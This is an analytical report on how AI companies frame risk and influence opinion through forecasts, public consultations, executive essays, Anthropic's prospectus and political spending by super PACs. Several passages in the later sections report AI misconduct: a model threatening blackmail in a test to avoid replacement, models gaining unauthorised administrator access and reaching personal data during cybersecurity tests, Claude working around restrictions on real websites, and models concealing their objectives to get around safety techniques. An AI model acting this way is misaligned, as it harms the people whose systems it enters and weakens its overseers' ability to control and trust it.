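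Outside economists had a chance to object to a draft. Anthropic thanked 18 of them for their comments and reported some of their criticisms, including a view that the extreme scenario was really a thought experiment. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one of them, Ben Moll, also argued publicly with Alex Imas that double-digit growth within a decade was implausible. Nolan added that the model doesn't address whether people who have lost their incomes could buy what AI produces.

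Independent forecasters also choose which futures to discuss. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040 and makes all AI research public. The group had earlier predicted that a race between companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It puts the question of control first and openly presents the scenario as a recommendation. Someone who read only *AI 2040* would also get a narrow view, but could compare it with Anthropic's and see what each leaves out.

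### OpenAI's blueprints

OpenAI has concentrated on policy proposals. In April 2026 it released a 13-page paper that suggested a public wealth fund, faster safety-net programmes and quicker construction of the electricity grid (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The accompanying announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), opens with "As we move toward superintelligence". OpenAI thus treats superintelligence as what Wack called a predetermined element, and leaves only society's response to it open.

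The company called its ideas a starting point that others could refine or challenge. It promised to welcome and organise feedback but did not commit to acting on it. It offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus computing credits, for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas", and planned discussions at a new venue in Washington. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun choosing grant recipients.

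Some critics saw the exercise as a substitute for binding rules. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that they called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, argued that OpenAI was presenting itself as humanity's responsible guide while it faced stronger competition and prepared to go public. A company's motives are a reason to ask which ideas it left out, though they don't make a wealth fund a bad idea.

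By November OpenAI was saying much more about loss of control. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the company had been stockpiling proposals since August for release after the midterm elections, including mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems. Chris Lehane, who runs its global affairs, said a company could chase the moment or "seek to inform the moment via the power of ideas". The plans also included calling data centres "AI compute campuses". OpenAI therefore sometimes raises loss of control itself, but it still decides when to do so and which remedies to present alongside it.

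Other large companies have been less systematic in public. Google DeepMind's institute publishes essays on desirable futures, such as Stephen Cave's call for a new utopianism. Microsoft took part in a 2025 consultation on AI agents organised by Meta, which has run the longest series of consultations in the industry.

### Asking the public

Three companies have tried to give ordinary people some influence over AI systems. OpenAI began with a grant competition, announced in *Democratic inputs to AI* (OpenAI, 2023), and later ran its own survey, described in *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Meta runs its Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

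| Programme | Participants | Who set the question | What the company undertook to do | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | At least 500 people required for each of ten projects | OpenAI supplied a list, and teams could add to it | Publish the results, with no duty to follow them | OpenAI set up a team to work on public input |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI chose the examples | Consider proposals in internal reviews | OpenAI accepted some changes to its rules and deferred or rejected others |
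| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | The researchers asked for a chatbot's rules, and participants wrote them | Train a chatbot on the results | A research model, and later one principle for Claude 3 |
| Meta's forums, 2022–25 | Between 257 and 1,545 people in each of four forums, and far more in one on virtual worlds | Meta | Let the results "inform" its decisions | One named tool, for muting people in virtual worlds |

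OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications for its ten grants of $100,000. Its suggested questions included how far an assistant should adapt to a user's tastes and when it should give medical advice. OpenAI limited the grants to questions about how models behave, because it could test a change of behaviour directly. One question, about which kinds of content developers should restrict, allowed for discussion of misuse. None was about how quickly to build more capable systems or whether to build them.

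OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes a problem with recruitment. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how the models behaved. Two teams also found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. That may be a reasonable conclusion from a good discussion, but a consultation can therefore reassure its participants whether or not the company uses their answers.

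Participants in the 2025 survey ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts. A separate AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people largely agreed with the Spec. This is weak evidence of public approval, because participants did not review the Spec itself and OpenAI picked the prompts. OpenAI also acknowledged that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it applied the rules, so its rankings might have matched the participants' for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

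**Collective Constitutional AI** gave participants more say. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. The researchers asked 1,002 Americans to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

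The researchers then scored the statements with a formula that protects minorities. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by that of the second. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score was about 0.77, above the effective threshold of 0.723. If everyone in one group agreed but only 60% of the other did, the statement scored 0.60 and failed, however large the first group was.

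About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version in all nine categories tested. The two models did equally well at language and mathematics. Anthropic kept its own constitution for the Claude 3 models, released in 2024, but added a principle about disability rights from this research.

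The organisers still decided who could take part and which statements were allowed. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Moderators also removed statements that a constitution could not put into practice, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Under that rule, they would presumably also have removed a demand that Anthropic slow down. These limits made sense for an experiment in training a chatbot, but the finished constitution cannot show whether participants wanted the company to build more powerful ones.

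Meta's forums involve the most discussion. Participants read background material, talk in groups of eight to ten, question a panel of industry experts, and complete surveys before and after. Meta prepares the material with Stanford and other outside experts, and Stanford publishes the results. The panel is also meant to correct misinformation, which gives people from the industry considerable influence when the facts are in dispute.

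In November 2025 Meta held a forum on AI agents with Microsoft and four other companies, for 503 people in India and the United States. One of the guiding questions in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* was "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" The wording implies that agents are valuable, but participants still expressed caution about using them for risky medical and financial tasks. They were more willing to accept agents for these tasks if people had to give final approval. Meta held another forum that month on AI wearables such as smart glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared that forum's participants with a control group, which helps separate the effects of the discussion from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

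A company can also ask about fears directly. In a study listed on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, nearly 81,000 Claude users described what they hoped AI would do and feared it might do. The question was open-ended, but people who avoid AI because they fear it were unlikely to be among the users.

### How much power do participants have?

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. She had seen officials invite poor residents to meetings about rebuilding their neighbourhoods and then carry on as planned. Her ladder has eight rungs, arranged by how much power people gain over the result:

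- **No participation:** manipulation and therapy, in which organisers set out to educate or "cure" the participants.
- **Tokenism:** informing, consultation and placation. People can hear and be heard, and under placation they can advise, but the organisers keep the right to decide.
- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which people negotiate with the organisers or take decisions themselves.

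Arnstein thought consultation could be a legitimate step towards fuller participation, but she called it a sham when offered on its own, because people then have no assurance that anyone will take their views into account.

Meta's forums and OpenAI's grants fit the consultation rung of Arnstein's ladder of participation. OpenAI's 2025 survey reached placation, since the company adopted some proposals and decided for itself what to do with the rest. Collective Constitutional AI is harder to place because participants' influence varied by model. They had something close to delegated power over the research model, which was trained on the highest-scoring statements. For the Claude models that people use, Anthropic took one principle and kept control of the others.

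"Participation-washing", a newer name for Arnstein's complaint, means consulting people in order to look accountable while keeping control of the important decisions. Mona Sloane and colleagues criticised AI developers for this in a 2020 paper, "Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning", warning that short consultations can take people's time and knowledge without giving them lasting influence.

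The organisers anticipated much of this criticism. OpenAI listed participation-washing among the failures that its grant recipients should guard against, and said the programme was meant to complement government regulation, not replace it. It also said that better methods mattered more at that stage than the answers. Huang and colleagues released their data and code so that others could criticise the work. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* defends the Meta forums on the principle that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss it and understand the reasons for it.

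Companies also have good reasons not to bind themselves to the results of a consultation. A thousand participants have no mandate from the many millions of people who use a chatbot, and participants who judge one example at a time may miss wider dangers. OpenAI's reviewers, for instance, considered whether a permissive rule that people liked could allow manipulation on a mass scale. A company that promised to follow survey results might also blame the public when something went wrong.

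The argument that these are early experiments is weaker now than it was in 2023. Meta says that public input can take time to affect long-term decisions, but the one change it names came from a forum on virtual worlds rather than one on AI. The principle that Stanford invokes seems to require a company at least to publish its response to each main recommendation and explain any refusal, which it could do without handing over decisions.

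Arnstein's ladder measures participants' power over the answers, so a consultation could reach a high rung while the company kept complete control of the questions. Most respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted to slow or halt the development of powerful AI, but neither view would have answered any of the questions that OpenAI suggested to its grant recipients or that guided Meta's forum on AI agents.

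## What do AI companies say about the danger in their own name?

Although their consultations mostly avoid the subject, company leaders do discuss loss of control in essays, interviews and posts under their own names. Readers therefore know whose interests are at stake, which isn't always true when a company pays a separate group to campaign. Some of the leaders' statements are alarming. The reassuring ones usually make one of five claims: the change will be gradual, the risk is under control, the benefits outweigh it, the worry is premature, or humans will stay in charge.

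### Reassurance about pace, safeguards and benefits

Sam Altman argued that change would be gradual in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", published on 10 June 2025. The singularity is the point after which machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee the results. Altman (2025) wrote that the takeoff had started but that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He reasoned that people adapt quickly, first marvelling that AI can write a beautiful paragraph and soon asking when it will write a novel.

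The flat level of concern in Pew's polls since 2023 partly fits this account, but people can also get used to something dangerous. Altman also gave a reason why change might stop being gradual: if AI can do a decade's worth of research in a month, progress will be "quite different". His plan began with solving the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. Companies would only then concentrate on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not discuss what they should do if they cannot solve the alignment problem.

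In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for the essay but objected that it was written to convince people everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Even the pro-growth commentator fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and thought the title itself was meant to persuade.

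In September 2026 Anthropic responded to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Even the strongest safeguards in the industry may still be too weak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he said the risk from current models was low.

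In his earlier essay "The Intelligence Age", from September 2024, Altman claimed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risk. In a passage quoted in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, he conceded that AI would not be "an entirely positive story" but wrote that "the upside is so tremendous that we owe it to ourselves" to work out how to handle the dangers. This makes the choice sound like one between building AI and giving up its benefits. Many people who worry about advanced AI risk want companies to build it later, which would only postpone the benefits. Postponement would still do harm, because people will die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Whether a delay is justified despite that harm depends on how dangerous the technology is and how much safer the delay would make it, and Altman estimated neither.

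Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030, and he urged governments to use existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. Weeks earlier, he had said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

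Nobody can justify a probability of exactly zero for such an event, but the deadline makes Huang's claim more modest than it sounds. The world could survive 2030 and still suffer a catastrophe in 2034, so on this point he and Hubinger may disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Huang went further when he called existential fears a "distraction", a judgement with no deadline (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

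### Who stays in charge?

AI companies quarreled openly in November 2026 over the promise that humans will stay in charge. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman told a *New York Times* conference that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic, but *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reported that they were criticizing a view common inside that company. People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions had told Mills that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

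Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

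Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In his post, which Castro (2026) covered for *Newsweek* in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he argued that AI should not govern society, because self-determination matters more than efficiency. He said that whether AI should do a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, depends on the task. He would consider slowing or stopping some uses, including AI that develops its own successors without enough human supervision.

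This distinction deals with some of Mills's examples. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anyone. An AI that distributes an economy's resources comes much closer to governing, though Amodei had offered that idea as a possibility, not a recommendation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his previous remarks. Axios stood by its report.

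Amodei also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

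The criticism is fair, at least for the quoted remarks. Altman said what he wanted and Wang said what society should refuse, but neither remark commits a company to keeping people in charge of any particular decision. The same standard is awkward for Anthropic, which said that Claude had written over 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times.

People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. An executive's promise never to hand over power would not prevent this.

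### What studies of company language can show

*The Compulsory Imaginary* compares two essays by the heads of competing AI companies: "The Intelligence Age", which is about 1,000 words long, and "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times longer. In it, Emilio Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines what a text includes, what it leaves out and how its wording supports the writer's position. The essays are of the same type and were published within weeks of each other, so features they share are less likely to come from one man's style.

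Barkett found four moves in both essays:

- The writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous promises. Amodei criticised leaders who sound like prophets before predicting that AI could double the human lifespan.
- He presents AI as the next step in history, which makes the decisions of particular companies look like fate.
- He admits that there are risks but does not let them change the forecast.
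- He makes his company seem essential to the future without mentioning its competitors, revenue or investors.

The paper also has a useful test for telling real caution from a polite disclaimer. An admission of risk counts as real caution if it narrows the claims that follow or introduces real alternatives. By that standard, "The Gentle Singularity" does a little better than "The Intelligence Age" because Altman says to solve alignment before spreading superintelligence. But removing that step would not change the rest of his forecast.

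Barkett concludes that the pattern comes at least partly from the position that OpenAI and Anthropic share. Two essays are thin support for this. Both are mainly about AI's benefits, and any hopeful essay about a new technology might show a similar pattern. Comparing them with essays by scientists who have nothing to sell would help to settle the matter. Amodei has also since written a very different essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, describes it as a 20,000-word warning. In it, Amodei wrote that if progress continued, AI would be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years, according to VandeHei and Allen.

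Another approach is to count words. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025, and tracked 75 concepts. Forms of the word "ethics" appeared in only 16 of the web articles, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer, and used it only in his previous job title. The website's articles from 2024 contained 7 mentions of ethics, 386 of risk and 687 of "safe" or "safety". OpenAI's research publications used the word "ethics" more often, with some form of it in 31 of the 180 the team reviewed.

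Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, which favours technical staff over social scientists and the communities that AI affects. They also call this ethics-washing, the use of ethical talk as cover for a company's conduct. The counts support the first conclusion better than the second, because a company that hardly uses the word "ethics" is not using it as cover. OpenAI may now use the word "safety" that way, but the study did not compare the company's words with its conduct.

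Counting mentions of a word can also mislead because the same word can serve different purposes. Mentions of "policy" reached 143 in 2017, mostly because in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), a "policy" is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Similarly, a mention of risk may be a warning or a claim to have dealt with the danger.

Neither method can establish motive. Altman might have written the same sentences whether he sincerely expected a gentle transition, wanted to calm legislators, or both. Private messages, early drafts and testimony would be better evidence, and Mills provides a little such evidence. She reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they feared it would feed the public backlash. But her sources were anonymous, and an executive who fears a backlash may still believe his own reassurances.

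### What Anthropic tells customers, readers and investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Under US law, investors in such an offering can sue over an important falsehood or a misleading omission without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. An essay on a chief executive's website carries much less legal risk.

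Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A catastrophe might also be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

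The table compares what Anthropic has said about loss of control in four places.

| Place | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| Advertising | The "Keep thinking" campaign of 2025 and the Super Bowl commercials of 2026 did not raise the subject. They sold Claude as a help with hard problems and as a chatbot without advertisements |
| Essays | Amodei concentrated on benefits in 2024 and on dangers in January 2026 |
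| Technical risk report | In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic judged the risk from its models at the time to be very low but not negligible |
| Prospectus | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" |

These statements don't directly contradict each other, because the risk report covered existing models, while the prospectus also covers future ones. But the low estimate in the risk report depended partly on Anthropic's ability to test how its models behave, and the company has now told investors that this ability may get worse. A customer who had seen only the commercials wouldn't know about the estimate or the warning.

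A prospectus is not a neutral estimate either, because a company is more likely to lose a lawsuit for leaving out a danger than for listing one that never arrives. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to list everything. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, written before the filing, journalists drafted a mock warning that the company could not guarantee its products would not bring down civilisation. The real warning was fairly similar. Investors also cannot judge the probability of a danger from words such as "could".

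The prospectus is stronger evidence about past events. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and reached somebody's personal information. Companies that leave out such events risk being sued by investors. In 2021 a US appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had described security problems as a mere possibility after it had already found one.

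The prospectus is also a sales document. In it, Anthropic's founders call the company "deeply values-driven" and present it as a way to gain AI's benefits while avoiding its dangers. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, which is one reason some critics treat its warnings as marketing. Yet Anthropic also acknowledged that its success depends largely on building the most capable models and that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, which a company that wanted only to advertise its caution would have little reason to volunteer.

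### Publishing bad news

AI companies sometimes publish damaging findings without being forced to. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that in a contrived test the model often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. On 9 October 2026 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

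These reports are good evidence that companies don't only reassure. They embarrassed Anthropic, and the October report gave critics specific incidents to use against it. But the company decided what to investigate, when to publish and how to describe the harm, which it called minimal. It also said of the cybersecurity incidents in its prospectus that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. That may be correct, but outsiders would need the underlying records to check it.

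The October report may not have been entirely voluntary. Anthropic published its prospectus 17 days later, and its lawyers may have expected that the company would have to tell investors about serious incidents anyway.

A company that searches hard for misbehaviour will find more of it, and may look worse than a competitor that hardly searches. The number of incidents each company publishes is therefore a poor guide to which is safest. If customers and journalists judge safety by that number, they give companies a reason to stop looking.

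### When is reassurance simply accurate?

In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. When it released the model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People who had called the fear overblown had a good case, but GPT-2 is no guide to the danger of models that can break into computers.

Reassurance is easier to check when it concerns particular systems over a stated period and comes with evidence that outsiders can examine. Hubinger's statement that current models pose a low risk meets the first condition, and it is more credible because he also warned publicly about future models. "Humans will stay in charge" is much harder to check, since executives have not specified which decisions they mean or what would count as losing control. Huang's forecast has a clear date, but nobody can confirm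 it until 2031, which is too late to help decide what rules to adopt now.

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman predicted that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and AI systems have since made major mathematical discoveries. He was right about the timing, but this gives little support to his separate claim that people will find the results manageable.

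## Who pays for AI messages that do not carry a company's name?

"Think Big" and "Jobs and Democracy PAC" are political committees in networks that people or companies in the AI industry help to fund. Their advertisements do not make that connection clear to viewers, whereas readers of an essay by Altman or Amodei know which company the writer runs. The larger network, Leading the Future, opposes rules it thinks would hold AI back, while its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

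### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a super PAC, so it has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) used those reports to trace $125 million to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna; the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave all of the $25 million that the super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026.

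Koltai does not list OpenAI as a donor. The Brockmans gave their own money, while Andreessen Horowitz gave company money and its founders also gave their own. Published totals often combine company and personal money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's gifts to super PACs and dark-money groups at over $180 million, but that figure includes both kinds, so it doesn't show how much any company chose to spend.

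Brockman, OpenAI's president, presumably shares the company's financial interests, but his spending does not reliably indicate its policy. He was funding a group that campaigns against regulation while OpenAI was preparing proposals for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful systems.

Leading the Future passes most of its money to other committees, which run the advertisements. By late October it had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to Think Big, which addresses Democratic voters, and American Mission, which addresses Republicans.

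Those two committees sent most of their spending through intermediary companies, so voters could not see which firms made the advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint filed in May by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money. The complaint alleges that each committee directed more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations that were registered on the same day and used mail centres as their addresses. The total sent through such companies had passed $30 million by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept. It is up to the election commission to decide whether the arrangement broke the law.

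Money from Andreessen Horowitz could pass through Leading the Future, American Mission and a Delaware corporation before paying for an advertisement in Texas. The viewer would see only American Mission's name. Finding the original donor would require looking up American Mission's filings and then Leading the Future's.

Build American AI, the network's fourth arm, is a dark-money group, so it has no donor filings to look up. When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. It would promote policies instead of candidates, above all federal rules in place of state-by-state ones.

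### Public First and Anthropic

The Public First network also combines super PACs with a non-profit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's political side, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) in The Intercept. Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that can give directly to candidates but depends on voluntary donations from employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

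| Donor | Whose money | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Personal, except for the firm's own gifts | $125 million in total by October 2026 | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | Company | $20 million in February 2026 and $20 million in July | Public First Action |
| Dario Amodei | Personal | $1 million by July 2026 | Public First's super PAC network |
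| Anthropic employees | Personal | Up to $5,000 each a year, from April 2026 | AnthroPAC |

Anthropic (2026) first announced that the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, but did not mention a ban on election spending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) understandably treated the money as campaign funding. In July, Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could "be used to influence the election of any candidate".

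The published figures are consistent with that restriction. Koltai found that Public First Action had sent $24.3 million to three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. By the end of June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, the non-profit said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Other donors could therefore have covered all the transfers.

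A restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly. If Anthropic pays for a group's policy staff and educational advertising, the group can spend more of its other money on elections. Public First Action also does not have to reveal who gave the other $60 million. It is a dark-money group in the same sense as Build American AI, although Anthropic announced its own gifts.

Meta has also backed political committees. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, reports that two of them had spent $1.6 million by 6 March, compared with $11.3 million by Leading the Future's network and $3 million by Public First's. The tracker's anonymity makes it weak evidence, and its figures cover only the start of the campaign.

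### Campaign advertisements that leave out AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for or against candidates and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's donors paid for advertisements from both Think Big and American Mission. In Utah, Think Big recommended the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while in Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

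Public First's committees used the same approach. In Texas, they supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred with advertisements whose attitude to President Trump depended on the target voters. Neither advertisement mentioned AI.

These messages could hardly have changed anyone's view of advanced AI risk, but they could still affect AI policy by helping elect the people who write the laws. The sums were large enough to matter in a small contest. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission had spent about $747,000 on Gober through late February, nearly half of all advertising spending on his behalf in the primary.

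Jain's survey found that few voters rank AI among their top issues, so a consultant who wants to win votes has good reason to talk about something else. This could explain why both Leading the Future and Public First left AI out of their messages. Some of Leading the Future's choices may also reflect the industry's knowledge that the public disliked AI, but that reason fits Public First less well because its call for safeguards is popular.

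The networks fought openly over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written a state bill to regulate AI. Sledge reports that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose him. Bores lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, though that doesn't prove the advertising decided the result. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

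Both networks then spent much less on congressional races. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance researchers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Primaries in safe seats also tend to offer better value, because fewer people vote and the winner is almost certain to enter Congress.

Leading the Future describes itself as bipartisan in its choice of allies, but its attack spending targeted only Democrats. In July, Citation Needed, an online tracker run by the writer Molly White, showed that the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans, $7.2 million supporting Democrats, $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

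Candidates' own advertisements were often more direct about technology. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies criticised technology companies, compared with only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against the large technology companies and counts a wide range of messages, including complaints about billionaire donors and electricity bills, so its total is weak evidence of fear of advanced AI. One advertisement in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for accepting support from an AI super PAC, making a campaign issue of funding that was meant to go unnoticed.

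### Build American AI's influencers

Sponsors can also use social media to stay in the background. In May 2026, the magazine WIRED reported that Build American AI was paying influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises the two-phase campaign.

In the first phase, influencers posted about family routines or getting more done at work and praised American AI. One woman stood in front of an American flag and explained how AI helped her every day. In the second phase, marketing agencies asked for videos about how Chinese progress might threaten American jobs, personal data and national security. They suggested that creators talk about the race with China while cooking or looking after their children. Some agencies offered thousands of dollars per video.

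Some of the first-phase posts were labeled as advertising but did not make clear who had paid for them, so viewers couldn't judge the sponsor's interests. They could easily assume that a company selling an AI app had bought the post, when the sponsor was a political group with a position on regulation.

The second phase used the familiar story of a race with China, in which foreign AI is the danger and building faster at home looks like the safe choice. Some influencers declined the work because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to make their lifestyle videos political.

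No federal rule requires influencers to disclose payment for political support on social media, and only a few states have such a rule, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some creators told the newspaper that campaigns had asked them to hide the payments. When the media-rating company NewsGuard posed as a buyer of political posts, 35% of the TikTok influencers it approached agreed to support midterm candidates without disclosing that they were paid (*Pay to Say*, 2026).

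OpenAI has also courted influencers under its own name, by inviting them to a retreat. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* quotes Meredith Lynch, a creator who accused the guests of "cashing their Sam Altman checks" at the expense of communities near data centres. She could make this criticism, which may be unfair to some of the guests, because she knew that OpenAI was the host.

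Besides hiring influencers, consultants connected to Leading the Future may have set up an apparently synthetic news site. *The Influence Machine*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that an investigator traced the site to political consulting firms with ties to the network. More than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy. These ties don't prove that the super PAC ordered the site, since consulting firms work for many clients.

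### Following the links

In November 2026, Model Republic published a more detailed investigation by Philip Dowdell, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* It described over 80 influencers on X who had "likely been paid" to promote articles about AI. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a campaign group critical of AI companies, so it had a reason to look for industry money. The investigation's method is easy to explain, and Model Republic published the data.

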